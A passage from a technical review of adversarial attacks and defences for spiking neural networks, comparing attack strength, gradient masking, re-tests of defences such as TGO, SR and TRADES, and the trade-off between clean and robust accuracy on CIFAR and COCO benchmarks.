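Poisson encoding has the highest implied robust accuracy in the table, at 36.40%, but it also had the weakest test. The best attack on it, HART with SA-PGD, succeeded on 63.60% of images. The attacks averaged gradients over ten random encodings and ran for only 50 iterations.

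ASSG also had little time to adapt. For Poisson encoding, Wang and colleagues raised the weight on past values in the running averages from 0.9 to 0.99, perhaps to smooth out the noise. After 50 iterations, M's starting value of 1 still has a weight of about 60%. A neuron whose distance stayed at 0.1 would then have M = 0.64 instead of 0.1, making its surrogate more than six times too wide. A run of several hundred iterations would be a fairer test.

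### SR and TGO without adversarial training

Liu and colleagues ran a second re-test in their SQE paper. They trained networks with SR or TGO, but without adversarial training, and attacked them at ε = 8/255 (CIFAR-10, WRN-16, T = 8, direct encoding). After 50 steps of PGD, accuracy was 0.25% with SR and 0.00% with TGO. For each attack, they tried several surrogates and RGA and reported the strongest combination.

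The SR result does not show that the original tests were too weak, because the original paper reported 11.70% accuracy under the same attack with a similar set of gradients. Its network had 86.57% clean accuracy, while the re-trained one had 92.62%, which suggests the penalty was weaker in the re-test. Liu and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.002 for every network, and their SR-trained VGG-11 kept 8.08% accuracy, so SR's effect without adversarial training seems to depend heavily on the architecture and settings.

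Three other training methods serve as controls for TGO. The table compares the accuracy under ten-step PGD reported in the original TGO paper by Wang and colleagues with the accuracy in the re-test.

| Training (CIFAR-10, WRN-16) | TGO paper, T = 4 | Re-test, T = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AT | 17.45% | 18.64% |
| RAT | 19.81% | 20.45% |
| TGO | 6.14% | 0.18% |

The two papers report similar results for the controls, so TGO's drop probably has a cause specific to that method. TGO normally adds noise to every membrane potential, but the training details in the re-test list only the maximum weight of its margin penalty. If Liu and colleagues left out the noise, they tested only half the method. If they kept it, trying several surrogates may have exposed gradient masking that the original attack missed.

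The papers' results for RFGSM, the attack with a random first step, also appear to conflict. TGO's accuracy was 71.38% in the original paper and 0.18% in the re-test. The two papers probably used the name for different attacks. With direct encoding, the re-test's RFGSM figures are within one point of its ten-step PGD figures for every network, which suggests that its RFGSM takes several steps.

The uncertainty about noise matters little for long attacks, since TGO's accuracy was only 0.45% after 40 steps of PGD in its own paper.

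### An object detector that stays confident

A classifier can fail only by choosing the wrong class, but an object detector can miss objects or report objects that are not there. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four spiking detectors on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard detection dataset. Three mostly stopped reporting objects. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, still reported 71% as many objects under ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255, but nearly all of these detections were wrong. Its mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 for correct labels and positions, fell from 0.528 to 0.042.

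An attack can reduce a detector's mAP far more than its number of detections, and a safety monitor that only counts detections could miss this failure. Kang and Baek measure the gap by subtracting the percentage of detections lost from the percentage of mAP lost. The gap is +63.0 percentage points for the spiking detector EMS-YOLO and −3.7 for YOLOv3-tiny, a related conventional detector that lost 99.6% of its detections.

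A stronger attack made the failure easier to notice:

| Attack on EMS-YOLO | Detections removed | mAP lost |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, ε = 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps, ε = 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps, ε = 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| APGD, 100 steps, ε = 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

Kang and Baek attribute this to the detector itself and reject gradient masking as an explanation. They point out that adversarial examples generated on other detectors had no effect on EMS-YOLO, that an attack aimed at membrane potentials affected only EMS-YOLO, and that PGD removed more detections as the number of steps grew.

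PGD removed far fewer detections at 8/255 than at 2/255, which is a reason to doubt its results in the table. The attack tries to lower the detector's total confidence, which normally removes detections. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a good optimiser should remove at least about as many detections with the larger budget. The drop resembles the third warning sign on the checklist. PGD's ten large steps along imprecise gradients probably overshot, and APGD corrected this with smaller steps.

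Transfer attacks are weak evidence against gradient masking when the detectors differ this much, and the other two arguments show only that the gradients carry some information. Kang and Baek did not try a query-based attack such as Square.

The failure is a real weakness whatever its cause, because an attacker can choose ten-step PGD to avoid alerting a monitor. But it occurred in only one detector, so it is weak evidence about SNNs in general. Kang and Baek suggest that it may be linked to EMS-YOLO being the only one of the four detectors suited to neuromorphic chips, but acknowledge that one model is not enough to settle this.

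### Weak attacks inside adversarial training

The attack used in training has the same weaknesses as the one used in testing. SNN researchers typically generate training images with five to ten steps of PGD and the ordinary surrogate, which Wang and colleagues describe as "far from optimal". This training gives some protection, since the AT network keeps 11.56% accuracy under the strongest attack, but it prepares the network for much weaker attacks.

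Using ASSG with 100 iterations during training would solve part of the problem, but each batch would need 101 forward and backward passes instead of six, about 17 times as many. Using ASSG in a five-step attack would probably achieve little, because its running averages would still be close to their starting values. Keeping each neuron's averages from one epoch to the next might help, although nobody seems to have tested this.

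RTE has not been tested against ASSG either. Its lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 1.7 points, and ASSG with SA-PGD lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES by 13 points. If the same attack lowered RTE's accuracy by slightly more or less than that, the lead could disappear or grow.

Other defences have more to prove:

- *MPD-SGR* deliberately moves potentials out of the surrogate's window, which is the kind of change ASSG can compensate for. Its main results use FGSM and seven-step iterative attacks.
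- TGO's results with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from attacks of up to 40 steps. On CIFAR10-DVS, its lead over plain adversarial training shrank from 4.1 points after 7 steps of PGD to 2.0 after 50.
- *HoSNN* (2023) gives neurons thresholds that adapt during inference to keep potentials close to their averages on clean images. A surrogate of fixed width may suit such neurons poorly.
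- *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* claims that some SNNs are naturally robust without any defence, based on FGSM and seven-step PGD.

The networks in the ASSG tests were trained at the full budget of 8/255. Most SNN defences are trained at 2/255 or 4/255, so they could lose proportionally even more accuracy under a stronger attack.

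### A sound evaluation procedure

A strong test is affordable. On one A100 graphics processor, 100 iterations of SA-PGD on 256 CIFAR-10 images took Wang and colleagues 15.4 seconds with ASSG and 11.3 seconds with the training surrogate. The full test set of 10,000 images would take about ten minutes. A sound evaluation would proceed as follows:

1. Attack an undefended version of the network first. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, its accuracy should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak to judge the defence.
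2. Attack the defended network with ASSG and SA-PGD, and tune the bound A. Add fixed surrogates of several widths and a method based on firing rates, because HART beat ASSG under Poisson encoding.
3. Start with at least 100 iterations and increase the number until robust accuracy stops falling. A run of 1,000 iterations on a few hundred images shows whether the main test stopped too early.
4. If the network or its encoding is random, average each gradient over many draws.
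5. Run Square Attack on the images that survive. If it fools many of them, the gradients are still unreliable.
6. Repeat the attack with larger budgets. Accuracy should never rise, and it should approach zero when the attacker may change pixels freely.
7. Count only images that survive every attack. Report robust accuracy as a share of all test images, together with clean accuracy, ε, T, the neuron model and the settings of each attack.

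## How much clean accuracy robustness costs

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at ε = 2/255 typically lowers an SNN's clean accuracy by one to three points. Training at 8/255 lowers it by roughly 11 points on CIFAR-10 and roughly 19 on CIFAR-100. The loss also depends on the method and architecture, because some combinations have both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than others trained at the same ε.

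### Changing a setting and changing the method

Many defences have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy, such as the weight λ in TRADES, γ in RTE or the quantization scale in SQE. Each of these trade-offs applies within one method, and another method may be better on both measures. We therefore can't conclude from them that a more robust network must be less accurate on clean images.

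Wang and colleagues' ASSG tests used SEWResNet19 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 for both training and attack. In these tests, TRADES beat standard adversarial training (AT) by 2.4 points in clean accuracy and 8.9 points in robust accuracy.

Changing the architecture can help in the same way. With AT at the same budget, a VGG-9 had 82.09% clean and 11.84% robust accuracy, both slightly higher than the SEWResNet19's. On CIFAR-100, the VGG-9 was 2.8 points higher in clean accuracy and 1.4 points higher in robust accuracy.

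*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses maps of the important regions of each image to guide adversarial training of conventional networks. The resulting networks had higher clean accuracy than those from other adversarial training methods, and comparable or better robust accuracy at perturbation sizes of 4/255 and 8/255. Machine-generated maps gave higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than maps drawn by people.

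### Why accuracy and robustness might conflict

The best-known argument that robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They construct a classification problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of input features. A single robust feature equals y with probability p and is too large for the attacker to reverse. The many fragile features are almost pure noise, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

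Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 fragile features. A single fragile feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06 can move the expected average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that uses the sign of the average is then right only 0.13% of the time. A classifier that uses only the robust feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

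No classifier can avoid this choice, however much data it learns from. If its clean accuracy is 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against such an attacker is at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), who introduced TRADES, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

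Natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an attacker can push across the decision boundary, so it equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. For the TRADES network in the ASSG tests, natural error was 18.94% and boundary error was at least 60.62%. Most of the network's errors under attack were therefore on images it classified correctly without one, so its robustness could improve a lot without any change in clean accuracy.

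Photographs probably do not force the same choice between accuracy and robustness as the constructed problem, where the robust feature is wrong 5% of the time by design. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are more than 16/255 apart. An image altered by at most 8/255 could therefore have come from only one class, so a classifier could in principle classify all these images and every permitted alteration of them correctly. On this view, the conflict comes from too little data and training methods that generalise poorly.

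*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) attributes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to how robustness is defined. The usual objective requires the same prediction for every allowed perturbation of an input, even where the true class probabilities change. Pang, Lin and colleagues propose an objective whose best solution is the true class distribution, so that perfect accuracy and perfect robustness no longer conflict.

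### The training budget

The table compares clean accuracy with and without adversarial training. The figures at 2/255 come from Liu and colleagues (T = 8) and from the TGO experiments of Wang and colleagues (T = 4).

| Dataset and network | Training budget | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11, T = 8 | 2/255 | 90.85% | 89.81% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16, T = 4 | 2/255 | 93.32% | 91.32% | 2.0 |
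| CIFAR-10, WRN-16, T = 8 | 2/255 | 94.05% | 91.18% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-9, T = 4 | 8/255 | 92.94% | 82.09% | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16, T = 4 | 2/255 | 73.46% | 68.57% | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16, T = 8 | 2/255 | 73.44% | 67.99% | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-9, T = 4 | 8/255 | 73.80% | 54.74% | 19.1 |

The two VGG-9 rows are the closest to a same-network comparison at 8/255, but they combine two sources. The undefended figures come from Zha and colleagues, and the adversarially trained ones from the supplement to the ASSG paper. The two groups trained their networks differently, so the accuracy losses could be off by a few points. Most tests at 8/255 use a SEWResNet19, for which there are no published undefended results with the same training.

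In their RTE paper, Wang and colleagues also report that larger training budgets raise robust accuracy but substantially lower clean accuracy, especially on CIFAR-100. The loss is smaller on easier data. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, their networks kept 90.68% to 94.00% clean accuracy after training at 8/255. On MNIST, Liang and colleagues' certified-style training cut the attack's error rate by 37.7% with a 3.7% loss of accuracy, but they tested only 300 images, so the loss amounts to about 11 images.

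The robustness gained from the larger budget is less certain. Under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255, the WRN-16 trained at 2/255 kept 15.17% accuracy, while the SEWResNet19 trained at 8/255 kept 41.87%. But poor gradients greatly inflated the second figure, since ASSG with SA-PGD reduced a network of the same design to 11.56%. Nobody has published results for that attack on the networks trained at 2/255, so the true gap in robustness between the two budgets is unknown.

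In a cleaner experiment, *SORA* (2026) trained conventional networks (ANNs) on CIFAR-10 at four budgets with each of four fast adversarial training methods. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD. The test budget evidently grows with the training budget, which is why robust accuracy falls from left to right.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
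| ATAS | 90.63%, 61.53% | 87.25%, 41.91% | 86.89%, 12.08% | 83.89%, 8.86% |
| MultiGrad | 87.56%, 66.49% | 80.62%, 43.33% | 73.50%, 36.65% | 74.87%, 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 87.40%, 66.44% | 79.05%, 48.73% | 69.36%, 37.54% | 61.20%, 29.23% |
| SORA | 87.85%, 66.86% | 79.90%, 48.64% | 72.18%, 37.32% | 67.66%, 27.12% |

For N-FGSM and SORA, raising the perturbation budget in training from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by about eight points. Their clean accuracies at 8/255, 79.05% and 79.90%, are very close to those of the SNNs trained at that budget. The loss of clean accuracy therefore seems to come from the training perturbation budget and to have little to do with spikes.

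A larger training budget can also reduce accuracy without improving robustness. At 16/255, MultiGrad suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but has no defence against PGD. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) trained conventional networks at budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 brightness levels and tested them against PGD attacks of 8 levels. Training at 4 gave the most robust networks, so matching the training budget to the test budget is not always best.

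### Gradient sparsity as an explanation

Luu, Luu and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation specific to SNNs in *Accuracy-robustness trade-off via spiking neural network gradient sparsity trail*, another version of which is titled *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*. They argue that sparse gradients weaken both attacks and learning because the attacker's gradient and the training gradient pass through the same layers.

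The first layer shows the connection most clearly. Let x be the input, W the layer's weights and d the error signal that arrives from the later layers. Then

gradient for the input = Wᵀ d

gradient for the weights = d xᵀ

If the surrogate or a pooling layer sets an element of d to zero, the attacker loses one neuron's contribution and training cannot update that neuron's weights for this image.

Their experiments used undefended SEW-ResNets with integrate-and-fire neurons and ten time steps. The input used phase coding, which encodes each pixel's brightness as a series of spikes with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. On CIFAR-10, a SEW-ResNet50 had an accuracy of 73.34% on clean images, 51.09% under FGSM and 40.55% under seven-step PGD (ε = 8/255). SNN-RAT, which uses adversarial training, had a clean accuracy of 92.69% but only 22.71% under PGD in their comparison.

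Luu and colleagues then replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes a gradient only to the largest value in each window, whereas average pooling divides it equally among all the values. The change removed the sparsity in the pooling layer and raised clean accuracy, but lowered accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset and network | Clean, max | Clean, average | PGD, max | PGD, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
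| CIFAR-10, SEW-ResNet18 | 73.78% | 75.76% | 34.33% | 25.72% |
| CIFAR-10, SEW-ResNet50 | 73.34% | 75.28% | 40.55% | 33.29% |
| CIFAR-100, SEW-ResNet18 | 42.19% | 43.32% | 13.47% | 8.65% |
| CIFAR-100, SEW-ResNet50 | 38.91% | 43.40% | 16.03% | 13.37% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, SEW-ResNet18 | 75.18% | 77.77% | 21.47% | 13.94% |

The pattern is equally consistent with their explanation and with gradient masking. When max pooling receives binary spikes, many windows contain only zeros. A new spike anywhere in such a window would change the output, but only one position receives a gradient, so the attacker gets no information about most of the changes that would work. Average pooling gives every position in the window a gradient, so PGD should become stronger even if the network is no less robust.

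Several other results point towards masking:

- Xu and colleagues attacked an undefended SEW ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with direct encoding and 
APGD. With the arctangent surrogate, which Luu and colleagues also used, the attack succeeded on 92.3% of correctly classified images.
- Undefended Spiking-ResNets, an older design, kept as little as 1.64% under PGD on CIFAR-100, so spikes alone do not provide the robustness.
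- Average pooling changed accuracy under FGSM by less than three points, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy under FGSM rose slightly for two of the three networks.

Luu and colleagues suspect that poor gradients affected their results. They checked that the gradients had a measurable size, but a large gradient can still point in an unhelpful direction. A direct test would keep max pooling in the forward pass and use average pooling's gradient in the backward pass. If the SEW-ResNet18's accuracy under attack then fell well below 34%, much of its apparent robustness would come from gradient masking.

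The theory has gaps too. A sparse error signal can still produce a dense input gradient, because one active neuron can pass a gradient to every pixel it is connected to. A weight whose gradient is zero on one image can still learn, because other images in the batch may update it. Luu and colleagues also derive a limit on the density of the weight gradient by dividing one upper bound by another, which is invalid. If A is at most 10 and B is at most 5, A/B can still exceed 10/5 = 2, as it does when A = 8 and B = 1.

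### Recomputing the trade-off under a stronger attack

The ASSG results can also be used to compare four training methods, if robust accuracy is again taken as 100% minus the attack success rate. The table gives the sum of clean and robust accuracy for each method, which is the score used in the RTE paper. All networks are SEWResNet19 with T = 4, and both training and attack use a perturbation bound of 8/255.

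| Training | CIFAR-10, clean + robust | CIFAR-10, break-even share | CIFAR-100, clean + robust | CIFAR-100, break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 78.69 + 11.56 = 90.3 | 57% | 51.90 + 6.81 = 58.7 | 76% |
| RAT | 80.03 + 13.56 = 93.6 | 51% | 55.38 + 10.36 = 65.7 | 64% |
| AT with SR | 77.93 + 23.00 = 100.9 | 41% | 52.11 + 12.32 = 64.4 | 63% |
| TRADES | 81.06 + 20.44 = 101.5 | 39% | 57.08 + 10.78 = 67.9 | 60% |

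TRADES has the highest sum on both datasets, though its lead over SR on CIFAR-10 is too small to matter. Under APGD with the training surrogate, SR was ahead on CIFAR-10, 117.1 to 114.8.

The sum of clean and robust accuracy is a poor summary because it weights the two equally. By this measure, an undefended WRN-16 scores higher than AT and RAT on CIFAR-10 and higher than all four methods on CIFAR-100.

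Equal weights amount to assuming that an attacker alters half of all images. If the attacker alters a share q instead, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy.

The break-even share in the table is the value of q above which the defended network does better than the undefended WRN-16. On CIFAR-10, TRADES does better only if more than 39% of images are under attack. These shares are approximate because the architectures differ. For someone who expects an attacker to alter every important image, robust accuracy alone is the relevant measure.

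The weights given to clean and robust accuracy can also change which defence is better. On CIFAR10-DVS, RAT has 82.50% clean and 55.40% robust accuracy, while TRADES has 76.60% and 63.20%. TRADES is better when the two are weighted equally, but RAT has higher overall accuracy when the attacker alters fewer than 43% of recordings.

Comparing whole curves avoids the need to decide in advance how to weight clean accuracy against robust accuracy. A researcher trains each method at several settings and plots clean accuracy against robust accuracy, as in the RTE paper's sweep of γ. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better for every user. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much clean accuracy the user is willing to lose.

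A curve should also be compared with a baseline, such as a mixture of two existing networks. Suppose a system sends a random 39% of images to the TRADES network and the rest to the undefended WRN-16. It would have about 89% clean accuracy and at least 8% robust accuracy, because no altered image can harm the mixture more than the worst attacks on each network separately. SQE without adversarial training has the same clean accuracy on a WRN-16 but only 6.06% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, a weaker attack, so its trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is no better than that of the random mixture.

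### Comparison with conventional networks

Under a weak attack, SNNs look as robust as conventional networks (ANNs) with similar clean accuracy. The table combines ANNs from *SORA* with SNNs from Wang and colleagues' RTE experiments (CIFAR-10, with training and ten-step PGD attacks at 8/255).

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ANN, N-FGSM | 79.05% | 48.73% |
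| ANN, SORA | 79.90% | 48.64% |
| SNN, AT | 79.04% | 44.99% |
| SNN, AT with SR | 78.55% | 51.61% |
| SNN, TRADES | 81.80% | 47.09% |
| SNN, RTE | 81.90% | 48.07% |

This apparent tie does not hold under stronger attacks. APGD with 50 steps lowers the TRADES-trained SNN's accuracy to 34.68%, and ASSG with SA-PGD lowers that of a network of the same design to 20.44%. Conventional networks have exact gradients, so switching to a better attack usually reduces their accuracy much less, as in Croce and Hein's comparison of APGD with PGD.

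RobustBench, a public leaderboard for conventional networks, uses AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with about 94% clean accuracy. Their network was very large and trained on many machine-generated images, so comparing it with spiking networks is not a fair comparison of spikes with continuous activations. The result does show that a network can have both high clean accuracy and fairly high robust accuracy on this dataset.

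No SNN comes close to that result. Among the directly encoded SNNs in the ASSG tests, the highest implied robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.00%. Poisson encoding reached 36.40%, but in a weaker test. The gap is smaller when the architecture is the same. Özdenizci and Legenstein's TRADES-trained VGG-11 ANN and the SNN converted from it differ by about 13 points.

### Training time, time steps and energy

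A defence can improve robustness with almost no change in clean accuracy but require more computation. For example, doubling the time steps of the adversarially trained SEWResNet19 from 4 to 8 made it more robust on CIFAR-10 without lowering its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 6.81% to 10.86% and clean accuracy stayed at about 52%. If neurons fire at the same rate, doubling the time steps also roughly doubles the number of spikes per image, and so the energy and delay.

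Using better attacks in training would also take more memory. For a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues measured 13.6 gigabytes with ASSG and 9.5 with the ordinary surrogate. RTE needs only slightly more resources than standard adversarial training.

Wang and colleagues state that TGO adds no computation after training. This is true of its margin penalty, but not of its noisy neurons if the noise stays on, as it did in their tests with averaged gradients. A chip would then have to draw a random number for every neuron at every time step, including the silent neurons, where an SNN saves most of its energy.
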